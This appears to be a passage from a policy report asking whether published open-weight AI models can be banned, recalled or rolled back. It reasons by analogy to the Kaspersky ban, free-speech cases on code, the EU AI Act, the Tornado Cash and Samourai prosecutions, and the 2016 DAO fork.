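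The Kaspersky ban is probably the best guide to how a ban on Chinese weights would affect existing copies. The Commerce Department stopped new sales in July 2024 and updates at the end of September. It did not penalise Americans who kept using the software, and it had little need to, because antivirus software soon misses new viruses without updates. A language model keeps working without updates, so a similar order would stop American companies from distributing it but leave downloaded copies as useful as before. The Kaspersky order also rests on IEEPA, so a ban on weights would face the same objections about foreign property and informational materials as sanctions.

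*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) asks what a ban would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's ability to run its own technology without depending on foreigners. The answers depend heavily on whom the ban binds. A ban on publication would bind American developers, who are easy to find and would mostly obey. A ban on distribution would bind websites such as Hugging Face, but not a mirror in another country. A ban on use would require inspecting private computers or relying on people to obey voluntarily. A foreign government that had seen the US government switch off Fable 5 would have good reason to protect its sovereignty by keeping its own copies of open models, whatever the United States did.

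Milder controls have the same problem. Just Security points out that export controls on open models would require developers to check who their customers are, which would end open access but do little about misuse inside the United States. Even if a developer checked the first thousand downloaders, any of them could pass the file on.

The main argument against restrictions is that openness is useful. In a letter published by Microsoft (2026), the industry argued that outside researchers can examine open models, find their weaknesses and build safeguards. It also warned that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure. The Anthropic episode supports this warning. The argument about outside research is less convincing for dangerous capabilities, because researchers can find them but cannot remove them from existing copies. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial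 for American AI leadership* objects to a ban on economic grounds, comparing it to US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says have raised prices.

Few of the participants want a complete ban. More than 230 companies and organisations signed the letter, according to dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied some critics' accusations that the company wanted a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and supported compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Tech Policy Press likewise calls a ban "a terrible idea" but would make open models meet the same safety requirements as closed ones. The disagreement is therefore about what happens to an open model that fails a test. A closed model can stay on the market behind extra filters and monitoring, but an open one has only the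 safeguards in its weights, which users can train away. Equal rules would therefore stop more open releases than closed ones in practice.

### Are weights speech?

Any US law against publishing weights would also face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) traces the relevant cases back to the 1990s, when the government restricted the export of encryption software.

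Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused to let him publish the program or a paper describing it. Bernstein won in the district court and again before three judges of the Ninth Circuit, who held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The judges expressly left object code out of their ruling. The full court withdrew their opinion to rehear the case, but before the rehearing took place, the government let Bernstein publish. People still cite *Bernstein* for the slogan "code is speech", though the withdrawn opinion has no legal force.

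In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which is still precedent, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming.

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) favours the government rather than developers. It concerned DeCSS, a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that the code was speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did and restricted expression only incidentally. DeCSS was already widely available online, which makes *Corley* the closest precedent for weights that are already public. The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, was troubled by that availability but granted the order anyway, partly because a refusal would have rewarded people for spreading the program.

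Rozenshtein argues that weights have a weaker claim to protection than source code does. A programmer can read source code, but even an expert cannot read billions of numbers and learn what a model's developer thinks. Having the weights helps people understand the model, but having any object helps people understand it. Rozenshtein borrows the example of a padlock from the law professor Orin Kerr. Handing somebody a padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that does not make it speech.

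*AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, 2024) applied this reasoning to SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed. The bill would have restricted the release of some models because of what they could do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions, even on source code. They usually ask whether the restriction serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and burdens speech no more than necessary, a test called intermediate scrutiny.

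Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, disagrees, but only about language models. Paradis argues that people choose the texts that go into a language model, and that the Supreme Court protects those who compile other people's speech. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts, for example, would give different answers from one trained on MSNBC. Paradis considers it irrelevant that nobody can read the weights, since nobody can read the grooves on a CD-ROM either. On this view, a restriction would have to pass strict scrutiny, meaning it must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

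The comparison with a CD-ROM is weaker than it looks, because a model writes new answers that nobody chose, while a CD-ROM always yields the text or picture that somebody put on it. The point about Fox News and MSNBC is a good one, but its importance depends on why the government objects to a model. If it objects because the model can help someone attack a power grid, a court could treat the law like the order in *Corley*. If it objects because the model repeats the Chinese government's opinions, the law is aimed at ideas, and the model's American readers have First Amendment rights even if the Chinese laboratory has none. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

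The government would probably rely on *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring the app's Chinese owner to sell it or see it banned. The Court did so because the app collected data on 170 million Americans. That reasoning applies to DeepSeek's chatbot but not to weights that people run on their own computers.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but proposes that any system for licensing them include First Amendment protections anyway. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, provides a model for such protections. Under it, a censor must decide quickly, go to court to make a refusal binding, and prove there that the refusal is justified. The June directive would have met none of these requirements. Anthropic received a confidential letter with no detailed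 reasons, and a customer, rather than the government, had to go to court.

These safeguards would burden the government little if its worry were unfounded, and would cause only a short delay if the worry were justified. That delay is tolerable only if the weights stay private in the meantime, which is another reason to make the decision before release.

### Recall under the EU's AI Act

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model, normally its developer, to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. This power took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after developers' duties began. A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power covers open-weight models, although they are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork.

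The Act defines "recall" only for AI systems, the finished products that people build on models, and not for models themselves. A recall is any measure meant to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. Withdrawing a system means preventing further supply.

For a hosted model, the difference between withdrawal and recall hardly matters, because the developer can do both by shutting down access. For downloaded weights, withdrawal means deleting the official files. Recall would have to go further, but the developer can do little more. It could publish a warning, ask people to delete their copies, and end the licence if its terms allow that, though the MIT licence has no termination clause. The developer of an open model also does not know who has it, so it cannot write to them as a carmaker can write to the registered owners of a recalled car.

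The definition of recall covers measures "aiming" at a result, so a developer could plausibly comply by making a serious attempt. A recall order would then amount to a withdrawal and a public notice. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) states flatly that released open-weight models cannot be recalled, and the Commission's power to order a recall does not refute that claim. The paper also warns that current governance systems are not equipped for the risks.

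The Act may still affect what businesses do. National authorities can order companies to withdraw or recall AI systems that break its rules, and they could easily find a bank whose chatbot was built on a recalled model. The threat of a fine could also make a developer more careful before release. Neither affects a private user, or a developer that has no business in Europe and is willing to ignore the Commission.

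### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. That is almost the reverse of the June directive, which cut off access to models that stayed in the United States.

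The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, as the American regulations do. It would also simplify licensing for open-source exports, which implies that some future releases would need a licence. If Beijing refused a licence for the successor to Kimi K3.1 Pro, people outside China would not get the new model, though they would keep their copies of K3.1 Pro. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

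The table sets out when each power applies and what it can do about copies people already have.

| Power | Stage | Addressee | Effect on existing copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary review | Before release | Developers of advanced models | None |
| US export controls on unpublished weights | Before release | Whoever holds the weights | None once the weights are public |
| US letter restricting access to a hosted model | After release | The company that runs the model | Ends use of the hosted model; no effect on downloaded weights |
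| US ban on technology from foreign adversaries | At or after release | Foreign suppliers and their American business partners | Could end much open distribution; private copies still work |
| EU restriction, withdrawal or recall | After release | The developer | Removes the official files; other copies remain |
| China's draft export controls | Before or at release | Chinese exporters | None; the draft exempts public technology |

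## What does prosecuting the developers achieve?

Prosecution can close services that need somebody to run them and deter other people from starting one, but it cannot remove code that runs without its developers. A New York jury convicted one of Tornado Cash's developers in August 2025, but use of the mixer kept growing. After a laboratory publishes a model's weights, it is usually even less involved in running the model than those developers were in running the mixer. Prosecutors can therefore more easily pursue people who sell harmful services built on a model than the laboratory that published it.

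### Alexey Pertsev in the Netherlands

Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev in August 2022, two days after the US sanctions. In May 2024 the district court of Oost-Brabant convicted him of money laundering and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. It also refused to return his Porsche and about €1.9 million in cryptocurrency, according to the court's summary, *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (Rechtspraak, 2024).

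The court found that Tornado Cash had laundered $1.2 billion in ether from 36 thefts, or $2.2 billion on a less strict count. The larger figure is about 30 percent of all the ether deposited by mid-2022, the same illicit share that Nadler and Schär's estimate implies. The court and the mixer's defenders therefore disagree more about who should be held responsible for the crime than about how much of it there was.

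Pertsev said that users were responsible for abuse and that the software's design made it impossible for him to prevent it. The court replied that hiding the origin of stolen money is laundering, and that the mixer does the hiding itself, so it is more than a tool for its users. The court held the makers responsible for how the mixer works because they designed it that way, and said that if Pertsev had wanted to be able to act against criminals, he should have built in a way to do so. He also knew about the abuse from chat groups he belonged to, which discussed thefts and stolen coins going into the mixer, and he kept developing it until his arrest.

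On this reasoning, immutability does not excuse the developer and is almost part of the offence. The court also faulted Pertsev for continuing to improve the tool and offer it to the public, but it objected mainly to the design.

Bijzonder Strafrecht's *Kritiek op vonnis in de Tornado Cash-zaak*, on a Dutch criminal law site, reports the criticism that the judgment fails to connect what Pertsev knew with what he did, or to specify when he had to know it. The timing matters because the developers locked the pools in May 2020, and the theft the court called the low point, $625 million from the game Axie Infinity, took place in March 2022. Pertsev could not have had that theft in mind when he wrote the pools, and he could not close them when he heard about it, but he could have stopped working on everything around them.

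Pertsev appealed within two days of the verdict, The Block reported in *Tornado Cash developer Alexey Pertsev appeals conviction* (2024). He left custody in February 2025 to await the hearing. His lawyer, Judith de Boer, argues that the conviction should be reversed because the mixer is decentralised, according to DL News' *Alexey Pertsev’s lawyer says ‘decentralised nature’ of Tornado Cash should reverse his conviction*. At a preparatory hearing, the defence challenged the prosecution's evidence and demanded more information about Chainalysis's tracing software, L33tz reports in *Pertsev Appeal*.

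### Roman Storm in New York

In August 2023, federal prosecutors charged Roman Storm and Roman Semenov with conspiring to launder money, to violate sanctions, and to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. Only Storm stood trial. In August 2025, a jury convicted him on the third charge, which carries up to five years in prison, but could not agree on the other two, which together carry up to 40 years.

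The word "unlicensed" is misleading because the statute also covers a money transmitting business that knowingly moves criminal proceeds, whether or not it has a licence. The jury considered this version of the offence because prosecutors had dropped the failure-to-register claim before trial.

Prosecutors had to explain how Storm ran a business when nobody could control the pools. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted* that he and his partners created the core features, paid for critical infrastructure, promoted the mixer and took out more than $12 million in profit. The infrastructure was mainly the website, and the profit came from the TORN token. Relayers had to lock up TORN to be listed on the website, so heavier use of the mixer increased demand for the token, and the founders held a large amount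 of it.

None of this required the power to change a pool. The case against Storm depended on the parts of the service that he could still have withdrawn but kept providing after he knew who was using them. The prosecutors stress that he continued after the FBI publicly attributed the Axie Infinity theft to the Lazarus Group. By then he could not have stopped Lazarus from using the pools, but he could have taken down the website. The founders did add a filter to the site that blocked sanctioned addresses, but a thief could get past it by first moving the coins to a new address.

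Storm's lawyers argued that he never transmitted anything, because users kept control of their own money. Judge Katherine Polk Failla rejected that argument in September 2024, before the trial, and held that the statute does not require control over the funds. Guidance issued in 2019 by the Treasury's financial crimes bureau treats someone who provides an anonymising service as a money transmitter, but not someone who merely supplies anonymising software. Each side can cite this guidance, because Tornado Cash was software with a service attached.

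Storm asked for an acquittal in September 2025, and the two sides argued the motion in April 2026. Failla had not ruled on it by late August, when she set the retrial on the two undecided charges for 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). Prosecutors had wanted the retrial to begin in October 2026.

Storm's lawyers also cite a recent Supreme Court ruling that the internet provider Cox was not responsible for customers who used its service to pirate music. Cox had received many complaints about piracy, so the ruling helps Storm argue that knowledge alone is not enough. However, it was a civil copyright case, and Congress wrote the money transmitting statute specifically to punish people who move money they know to be criminal.

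Storm also complains that Chainalysis, which helped the government build its case, earned fees as a Tornado Cash relayer in 2022. Other people's conduct is no defence. But if earning money from the mixer were enough for a conviction, Chainalysis could be convicted too, so the case against Storm must depend on what he knew and what he kept running.

### Samourai Wallet and Bitcoin Fog

Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill founded Samourai Wallet, a bitcoin app with a mixer called Whirlpool. Its users also kept their own keys, but a company server had to arrange each batch of exchanges. Both men pleaded guilty in 2025 to conspiring to run a money transmitting business that knowingly moved criminal proceeds. Rodriguez received five years in prison and Hill four, and each was fined $250,000, according to the IRS's *Founders of Samourai Wallet cryptocurrency mixing service sentenced* (2025).

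The court ordered Samourai's developers to forfeit $237.8 million, all the traceable criminal money, but accepted about $6.4 million, the fees Samourai had earned. The criminal money was less than 12 percent of the $2 billion or more that passed through the service. The Dutch court's figures imply a much larger share for Tornado Cash, so the proportion of criminal money cannot explain why the Samourai case was easier.

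The founders' own statements explain it better, because they make it hard for the founders to claim that they published a neutral tool. Hill recommended Whirlpool on a darknet forum to somebody who wanted to clean "dirty BTC". Rodriguez publicly encouraged the hackers of a social media platform to send in their proceeds, and privately described mixing as "money laundering for bitcoin".

In December 2025 President Trump said he would "take a look" at a pardon for Rodriguez, according to The Block's *Trump to review pardon for Samourai Wallet co-founder Keonne Rodriguez*.

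Roman Sterlingov's case is the simplest of the four because Bitcoin Fog, the mixer he ran, took custody of customers' coins. Sterlingov denied running it. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that a federal appeals court upheld his conviction in September 2026, finding the forensic evidence linking him to the mixer reliable enough.

| Defendant | Control over the mixing | What he ran or earned from | Outcome |
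|---|---|---|---|
| Pertsev | None over the pools after May 2020 | Further development of the tool | 64 months; appealed |
| Storm | None over the pools after May 2020 | Website, relayer listing, token | Guilty on one charge; retrial on two set for April 2027 |
| Rodriguez and Hill | Could switch off the mixing server | App, server, fees | Five and four years |
| Sterlingov | Held the coins | The whole service | Conviction upheld |

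### Neutral tools and running services

Coin Center, a think tank, and the DeFi Education Fund, a lobby group, make the fullest case for the developers in their *Expert opinion to the Court of Appeal in the Netherlands*, written at the request of Pertsev's lawyers. The *Expert opinion* points out that carmakers are not liable when drivers use cars as weapons. In its closer examples, Google keeps paying for Gmail's servers after learning that somebody used Gmail to sell stolen goods, and the developers of a payments app keep fixing bugs after somebody launders money through it. The two groups argue that if Pertsev is guilty, developers must foresee every misuse and shut down as soon as a criminal gets through.

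The comparison with cars suits the pools, because the developers permanently gave up control of them. It suits the website less well, because the developers ran it themselves, while a carmaker doesn't drive the cars it sells. Gmail is a closer comparison, but Google can close an account when it learns of a crime, and often does, whereas Tornado Cash had no accounts for its developers to close. The defence says this makes the developers innocent, while the Dutch court treated it as their own doing. The law is also stricter with people who move money than with people who carry mail, and has required banks to check their customers for decades.

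Coin Center and its co-authors say that the Pertsev verdict has already significantly chilled open-source development. At a Dutch conference, a lawyer for the blockchain company Aztec Labs predicted that founders would set up outside the EU, according to the DeFi Education Fund. Both have an interest in saying so, but other companies' reactions to the Samourai arrests in April 2024 provide some independent evidence. Within about ten days, the maker of the Phoenix bitcoin wallet announced that it was leaving American app stores, and zkSNACKs announced that it would close the mixing service it ran for Wasabi, a rival of the Samourai wallet.

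### The incentive to give up control early

A developer who read only the American case would conclude that owning nothing after launch is safest. Prosecutors relied on the website, the token and the relayer listing as evidence that Storm was running a business. Someone who had published the same contracts, given up the keys and done nothing more would have been much harder to charge. The Dutch verdict points to nearly the opposite conclusion, since the court blamed Pertsev for building something he could not stop.

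American politicians have mostly moved towards protecting developers who lack control. Two weeks after the Storm verdict, Matthew Galeotti, a senior Justice Department official, said that "writing code without ill intent is not a crime". He added that the department would not bring new charges of the kind Storm was convicted on if the software is truly decentralised and no third party has custody and control of users' assets. This policy does not bind the next administration, which is one reason developers want a statute.

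The Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act, which Senators Cynthia Lummis and Ron Wyden introduced in January 2026, would establish that a developer who cannot control users' money is not a money transmitter. The House had passed a similar provision in July 2025 as part of the CLARITY Act, a larger bill on cryptocurrency markets. Another House proposal, the Promoting Innovation in Blockchain Development Act, would rewrite the criminal statute to cover only people who control customers' funds, which would have undercut the charge on which the jury convicted Storm. None of the three proposals is aimed at the laundering and sanctions charges that Storm faces in 2027.

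Such laws are fair to people who have no control, but they also encourage developers to give up control. A developer who keeps an emergency switch to protect users takes on a legal risk that a more careless developer avoids. A better rule would protect developers who keep a narrow power to pause or repair a contract, as long as they cannot take users' money.

### Publishers of weights and sellers of services

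The American theory is a poor fit for publishers of model weights. After uploading a model, a laboratory has no website that users must pass through and no token that gains value with each use. It does not see how people use their own copies, so it rarely has the kind of specific knowledge that led to Storm's conviction. AI also has no general equivalent of the money transmitting statute, so a prosecutor would usually have to show that the laboratory conspired in a particular crime or intentionally helped with it.

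Many laboratories also host their own models for paying customers, and in that role they resemble Storm much more closely. They receive every request, earn money from it and can refuse it. If a laboratory learned that a customer was using its servers to write ransomware and kept serving that customer, a prosecutor could describe its conduct in much the same terms as the operation of the Tornado Cash website.

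The Dutch reasoning is more threatening to publishers, because a prosecutor could argue that a laboratory that wanted to prevent misuse should have built in a way to stop it. But Tornado Cash conceals the origin of money every time it works, which is what laundering law forbids, whereas most uses of a general model are legal. Nobody yet knows how to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning by a determined user, so taken literally, this demand would amount to a ban on releasing weights. A criminal court is a poor place to decide on such a ban. The reasoning makes more sense for models trained for a criminal purpose, and some countries are making it an offence even to possess certain models of that kind.

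So far the authorities and the companies affected have gone after operators and users:

- In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 (no connection with Roman Storm), which used stolen customer credentials to get into Microsoft's hosted OpenAI models and resold the access, with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities. A court let Microsoft seize the group's website. The company later named four members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.
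- In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 websites that turn photographs of women and girls into fake nudes. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in six months. Several went offline, and one company agreed to pay $100,000.
- In May 2024 federal prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man, Steven Anderegg, with using Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, to make obscene pictures of children. They did not charge the company that released it.

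The first two cases are civil, and the first concerns closed models. They still show that an operator is easier to take legal action against than a publisher, because an operator needs a website, a way of taking payment, and customers who can find both.

Closing a service leaves the model it runs on intact. WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals in 2023, ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model from the non-profit group EleutherAI. Its creator shut WormGPT down that August, soon after the journalist Brian Krebs identified him. GPT-J stayed online, and by 2025 other sellers were using the WormGPT name for services built on newer models, including the open-weight Mixtral.

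### Proposals to make AI developers liable

Current proposals rely more on damages than on prison. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that had one Republican backer in early December 2026, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. A victim suing under the act would have an easier task than Storm's prosecutors, who had to prove what he knew.

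How far a rule like that would reach open weights depends on whether courts decide that a model is still the developer's after a stranger has fine-tuned it, and on how they interpret "unintended". If an agent breaks into a company's network while doing an innocent task, clearly nobody intended the break-in. But a criminal who tells a model to break in does intend it, so a developer could argue that the criminal alone should be liable.

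An earlier Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act of September 2025, takes up the first question. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective design, but a business that substantially modifies a system before deploying it would take on a developer's liability. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, also covers software. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for defects in that product. Under either approach, a bank's customer harmed by a model could sue the bank, while a hobbyist would often have nobody worth suing.

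Tying liability to control could reward developers for giving up control of their models, as with smart contracts. A company that hosts a model can see misuse and stop it, so it may have to pay if it fails to. If it releases the weights instead, it can't see the misuse and can argue that it had no control. A law meant to make AI safer could therefore favour irreversible releases. Lawmakers can avoid this by attaching the duty to the decision to release, for example by requiring developers to test for dangerous capabilities before uploading the weights and making them liable if they don't.

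### How far the deterrent reaches

The aftermath of the Samourai arrests is the clearest evidence of what a prosecution can do. American authorities and their partners seized the server, which stopped Whirlpool, and two other companies withdrew services without being charged. The prosecution deterred identifiable businesses, but only for about as long as the threat seemed real. Phoenix returned to American app stores in April 2025, after the Justice Department announced a softer policy, and Wasabi users could still mix through servers that other people ran.

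Most American AI laboratories are businesses of that kind, with far more to lose than a wallet company. Convicting one executive for releasing a model would probably end open releases by large American firms, even of harmless models, because their lawyers would not wait to find out where the legal limit was. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, however, are in China, which does not extradite its own citizens. Portugal extradited Hill in July 2024, but Semenov has never appeared before the court in New York.

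## Was the DAO fork a recall, and could models have one?

The DAO fork was a refund rather than a recall, and open-weight models could not have even that remedy. In July 2016 the people running Ethereum agreed to change their shared ledger, taking stolen ether from a thief and returning it to its owners. They left the faulty program in place. The change worked because ether is worth little on a ledger that other people have abandoned. A similar agreement would not work for released models, because a copy of a model works just as well for someone who ignores it.

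### How the ether left The DAO

The DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation) was an investment fund run by a smart contract. Investors sent it ether in exchange for tokens and voted on which projects to fund. It raised more than $150 million in May 2016, according to Fortune (2016).

A token holder who disagreed with the majority could "split", which moved the holder's share of the ether into a new fund, a child DAO. The code for splitting paid out before it updated its books. Suppose an attacker holds tokens worth 1 ether:

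1. The attacker's program asks to split, and the contract moves 1 ether into the child DAO.
2. Before cancelling the attacker's tokens, the contract makes a payment to the attacker's program, which gives that program a chance to run.
3. The program asks to split again. The tokens still count, so the contract moves another ether.

Repeating this 20 times in one transaction would move 20 ether for tokens worth 1 ether. Ethereum's creator, Vitalik Buterin, announced the attack on 17 June while it was still happening. The attacker took about a third of the fund. In an open letter, someone claiming to be the attacker said they had "rightfully claimed" 3,641,694 ether by using a feature of the code.

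The DAO's own rules gave others time to respond. Buterin (2016) explained in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* that a child DAO had to stay closed for about 27 days, so the attacker could not withdraw anything before 14 July. The attacker then needed to pass another proposal in the child DAO, and Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* gives 21 July as the deadline for a rescue. Meanwhile, friendly hackers used the same flaw as the attacker to move the rest of the ether into a "Whitehat DAO", according to the computer science blog Hacking Distributed (2016).

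### The freeze that miners abandoned

Buterin's announcement proposed a soft fork, a change that makes miners refuse some transactions that used to be valid. Under this one, they would have refused any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its children. *DAO Wars* (Szilágyi, 2016) describes how miners were to vote by adjusting the limit on computation in each block, which they could already do. The freeze would begin if the limit was 4 million units or less at block 1,800,000, and doing nothing counted as a vote against it.

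Two days before the freeze was due, Hacking Distributed pointed out that it would let anyone clog the network for free. The sender of a failed Ethereum transaction normally still pays for the computation it uses. Under the freeze, miners would have had to run a transaction to find out whether it touched The DAO, then discard it without collecting a fee if it did. An attacker could have sent heavy calculations that touched The DAO only in the last step. Lange (2016) confirmed the problem in *Security Alert*, on the Ethereum Foundation's blog, and noted that there was still time to find something better. Miners reversed their votes within hours.

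Hacking Distributed's *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* (2016) went further, arguing that even a majority of miners could not refuse transactions with a particular contract without exposing themselves to crippling attacks. That now looks too strong, since large block builders filtered out Tornado Cash transactions for months without suffering such attacks. The post also conceded that miners can easily block a particular sender, because they can read the sender's address without running any code. Validators on another blockchain blocked transactions by sender nine years later.

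### The vote and the hard fork

That left a hard fork, which would split the network unless everyone adopted it. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote that there was no right decision and that the Foundation could not decide alone. People could vote with their ether on a website called Carbonvote, and the result would determine whether Geth, a widely used program for running Ethereum, supported the fork by default. Users could override that setting.

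Futurism reported that about 87 percent of the ether voted was in favour of the fork. But Buterin's *Notes on Blockchain Governance* (2017) puts turnout at only 4.5 percent, so the holders of less than 4 percent of all ether had voted for it.

Roughly 85 percent of miners were on the new chain when *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) announced the result on 20 July. That figure probably also overstates their enthusiasm. In one mining pool, 65 percent of the vote was against supporting the fork, but the pool supported it anyway because the other large pools were going to, and it did not want to lose income by mining on a chain that would probably be abandoned.

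At block 1,920,000, the new software moved about 12 million ether, including the ether the friendly hackers had rescued, into a refund contract. Token holders could exchange 100 tokens for 1 ether through it, and they had already reclaimed 4.5 million ether by the time Buterin wrote.

*EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017), the formal record of the fork, describes it as an "irregular state change". The fork moved balances but did not change Ethereum's rules for running programs and building blocks, or erase the attacker's transactions from the ledger's history. The refund contract's code, which *EIP-779* reproduces, shows that the fork was not a recall, because it left The DAO in place. When a holder asks for a refund, the refund contract calls The DAO's own contract to look up the holder's balance and collect the tokens, so nobody could have got a refund if the fork had removed The DAO. Anyone could also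 still copy the faulty code and launch it again.

### The chain that refused

Some people rejected the fork and kept running the original chain, which they named Ethereum Classic. In *Onward from the Hard Fork*, Buterin (2016) told users that everyone who had held ether before the fork now had coins on both chains. The attacker kept the stolen coins on the old chain. In September, Fortune (2016) valued that chain at $119 million and the attacker's share at about $7 million.

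Ethereum Classic's declaration of independence argues that Ethereum promised immutability when it advertised applications that "run exactly as programmed", and that its leaders broke the promise when they disliked the outcome. It also objects that one ether was no longer as good as another once a majority could decide whose coins to seize. Its complaints about procedure are stronger. It calls the vote unrepresentative and says the developers described it as unofficial until the day before they relied on it. The developers also left out a safeguard against replay attacks, in which somebody copies a payment made on one chain and repeats it on the other, so people who spent their old coins could also lose their new ones. Critics quoted by Fortune added that some influential supporters of the fork had invested in The DAO and would get their money back.

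Supporters of the fork replied that a community may correct an obvious theft. Buterin's later essay on governance gives them a better argument than the vote does. Buterin argues that the final power over a blockchain always lies in each person's freedom to choose which software to run, and that a vote is only a signal that helps people make the same choice. On that view the fork forced nobody, and the survival of Ethereum Classic supports this claim. But that freedom is worth little to someone who depends on the majority, as shown by the mining pool that joined against its members' wishes.

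The two sides also meant different things by immutability. Under Ethereum's rules, nobody could change The DAO's code before or after the fork. But people had to trust each other to keep those rules, and in 2016 most of them made an exception.

### Why Parity's users got no fork

Ethereum has not made such an exception since. In November 2017 a user took control of and then deactivated a contract that held shared instructions for many wallets made by Parity Technologies. Fortune (2017) quotes the researcher Patrick McCorry as saying that only a hard fork could reactivate it. According to IBTimes UK's *Ethereum wallet firm was warned about critical bug*, the accident locked 513,774 ether, then worth $162 million, in 587 wallets.

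A rescue would have been simpler than in 2016, since there was no thief and no deadline. A proposal called EIP-999 would have restored the code of that one contract without taking money from anyone. Yet in an April 2018 vote weighted by ether held, about 55 percent opposed it, and the network never adopted it.

One opponent in the developers' forum thread *EIP-999* argued that such changes should not happen "unless the entire platform is in jeopardy" and worried about who would ask next. Another participant thought small losses spread over many people might justify a rescue if it were cheap and followed a fair process. Bitcoin Magazine reported that Parity said it had "no intention to split the Ethereum chain", although a Parity developer had suggested the proposal.

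The size of the loss probably mattered more than the principle. The 2016 fork moved about 15 percent of all ether, so a large part of the community wanted a refund or feared what a thief with that much ether might do. The Parity wallets held about half of one percent, most of it belonging to a project led by one of Parity's founders. Parity had also been warned about the flaw in August. A draft Ethereum Improvement Proposal proposed objective standards for such rescues because requests to recover frozen funds were "almost never successful", but standards don't give people unaffected by a loss a reason to support a rescue.

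### Interventions by validators since then

Smaller groups have found it easier to act. On 22 May 2025 a thief took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Sui had little more than a hundred validators, and within hours enough of them refused transactions from the thief's addresses to freeze about $162 million. The remaining $60 million or so had already crossed to Ethereum, where Sui's validators could not freeze it. A week later, validators and the people who had staked coins with them approved an upgrade that moved the frozen money without the thief's signature. About 91 percent of the voting power was in favour, and no rival chain survived.

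Control of BNB Chain is even more concentrated. In October 2022 an attacker forged a message to a bridge and created 2 million of the chain's coins, worth about $570 million. The network's 26 active validators stopped the whole chain, but roughly $100 million had already left. Both rescues were much faster than Ethereum's, but the same small groups could use this power against anyone, including a user whom a government dislikes.

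The cases suggest that a reversal needs a single record that everyone relies on, a few operators whose decision is final, time before the loss becomes permanent, and broad agreement. A small group of operators can make up for a shortage of time, as on Sui. Ethereum managed a reversal in 2016 with far more participants because it had five weeks. Parity's users had plenty of time but did not agree on a reversal. Lack of agreement also helps explain why nobody forked Ethereum to exclude Tornado Cash, which many users considered legitimate.

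| Case | Time to act | Whose agreement counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO, 2016 | About five weeks | Most miners, exchanges and users | Ether refunded, but the old chain survived |
| Parity, 2017 | No deadline | Most miners, exchanges and users | No rescue |
| Cetus on Sui, 2025 | Hours | About a hundred validators | $162 million recovered, $60 million out of reach |
| Published model weights | Until the first download finishes | Each holder separately | Nothing to reverse |

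### Why copies of a model have nothing to roll back

Buterin's *The Meaning of Decentralization* (2017) describes a test of whether a system cut in half, with users on both sides, could keep working as two independent systems. File-sharing networks such as BitTorrent pass, and so does the English language, because two pairs of speakers need not agree on anything. A blockchain fails because its users depend on one agreed state. Model weights pass, like BitTorrent, because deleting half the world's copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro would not change the answers the remaining copies give.

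This removes the pressure that made the 2016 fork work. A miner who stayed on the old chain earned coins worth a fraction of the new ones, but a copy of a model works just as well after other people delete theirs. Even if nearly everyone voted against a dangerous model, the person who most wanted to misuse it would be no worse off.

A fork can return stolen ether because ether is an entry in the ledger, but it cannot make people forget a secret they have read on Ethereum. Model weights are information, like the secret, so the time to act ends when the first outsider finishes downloading them. A connection of 1 gigabit per second can carry all 5.6 terabytes of Kimi K3.1 Pro in about twelve and a half hours, and a 16-gigabyte model in about two minutes.

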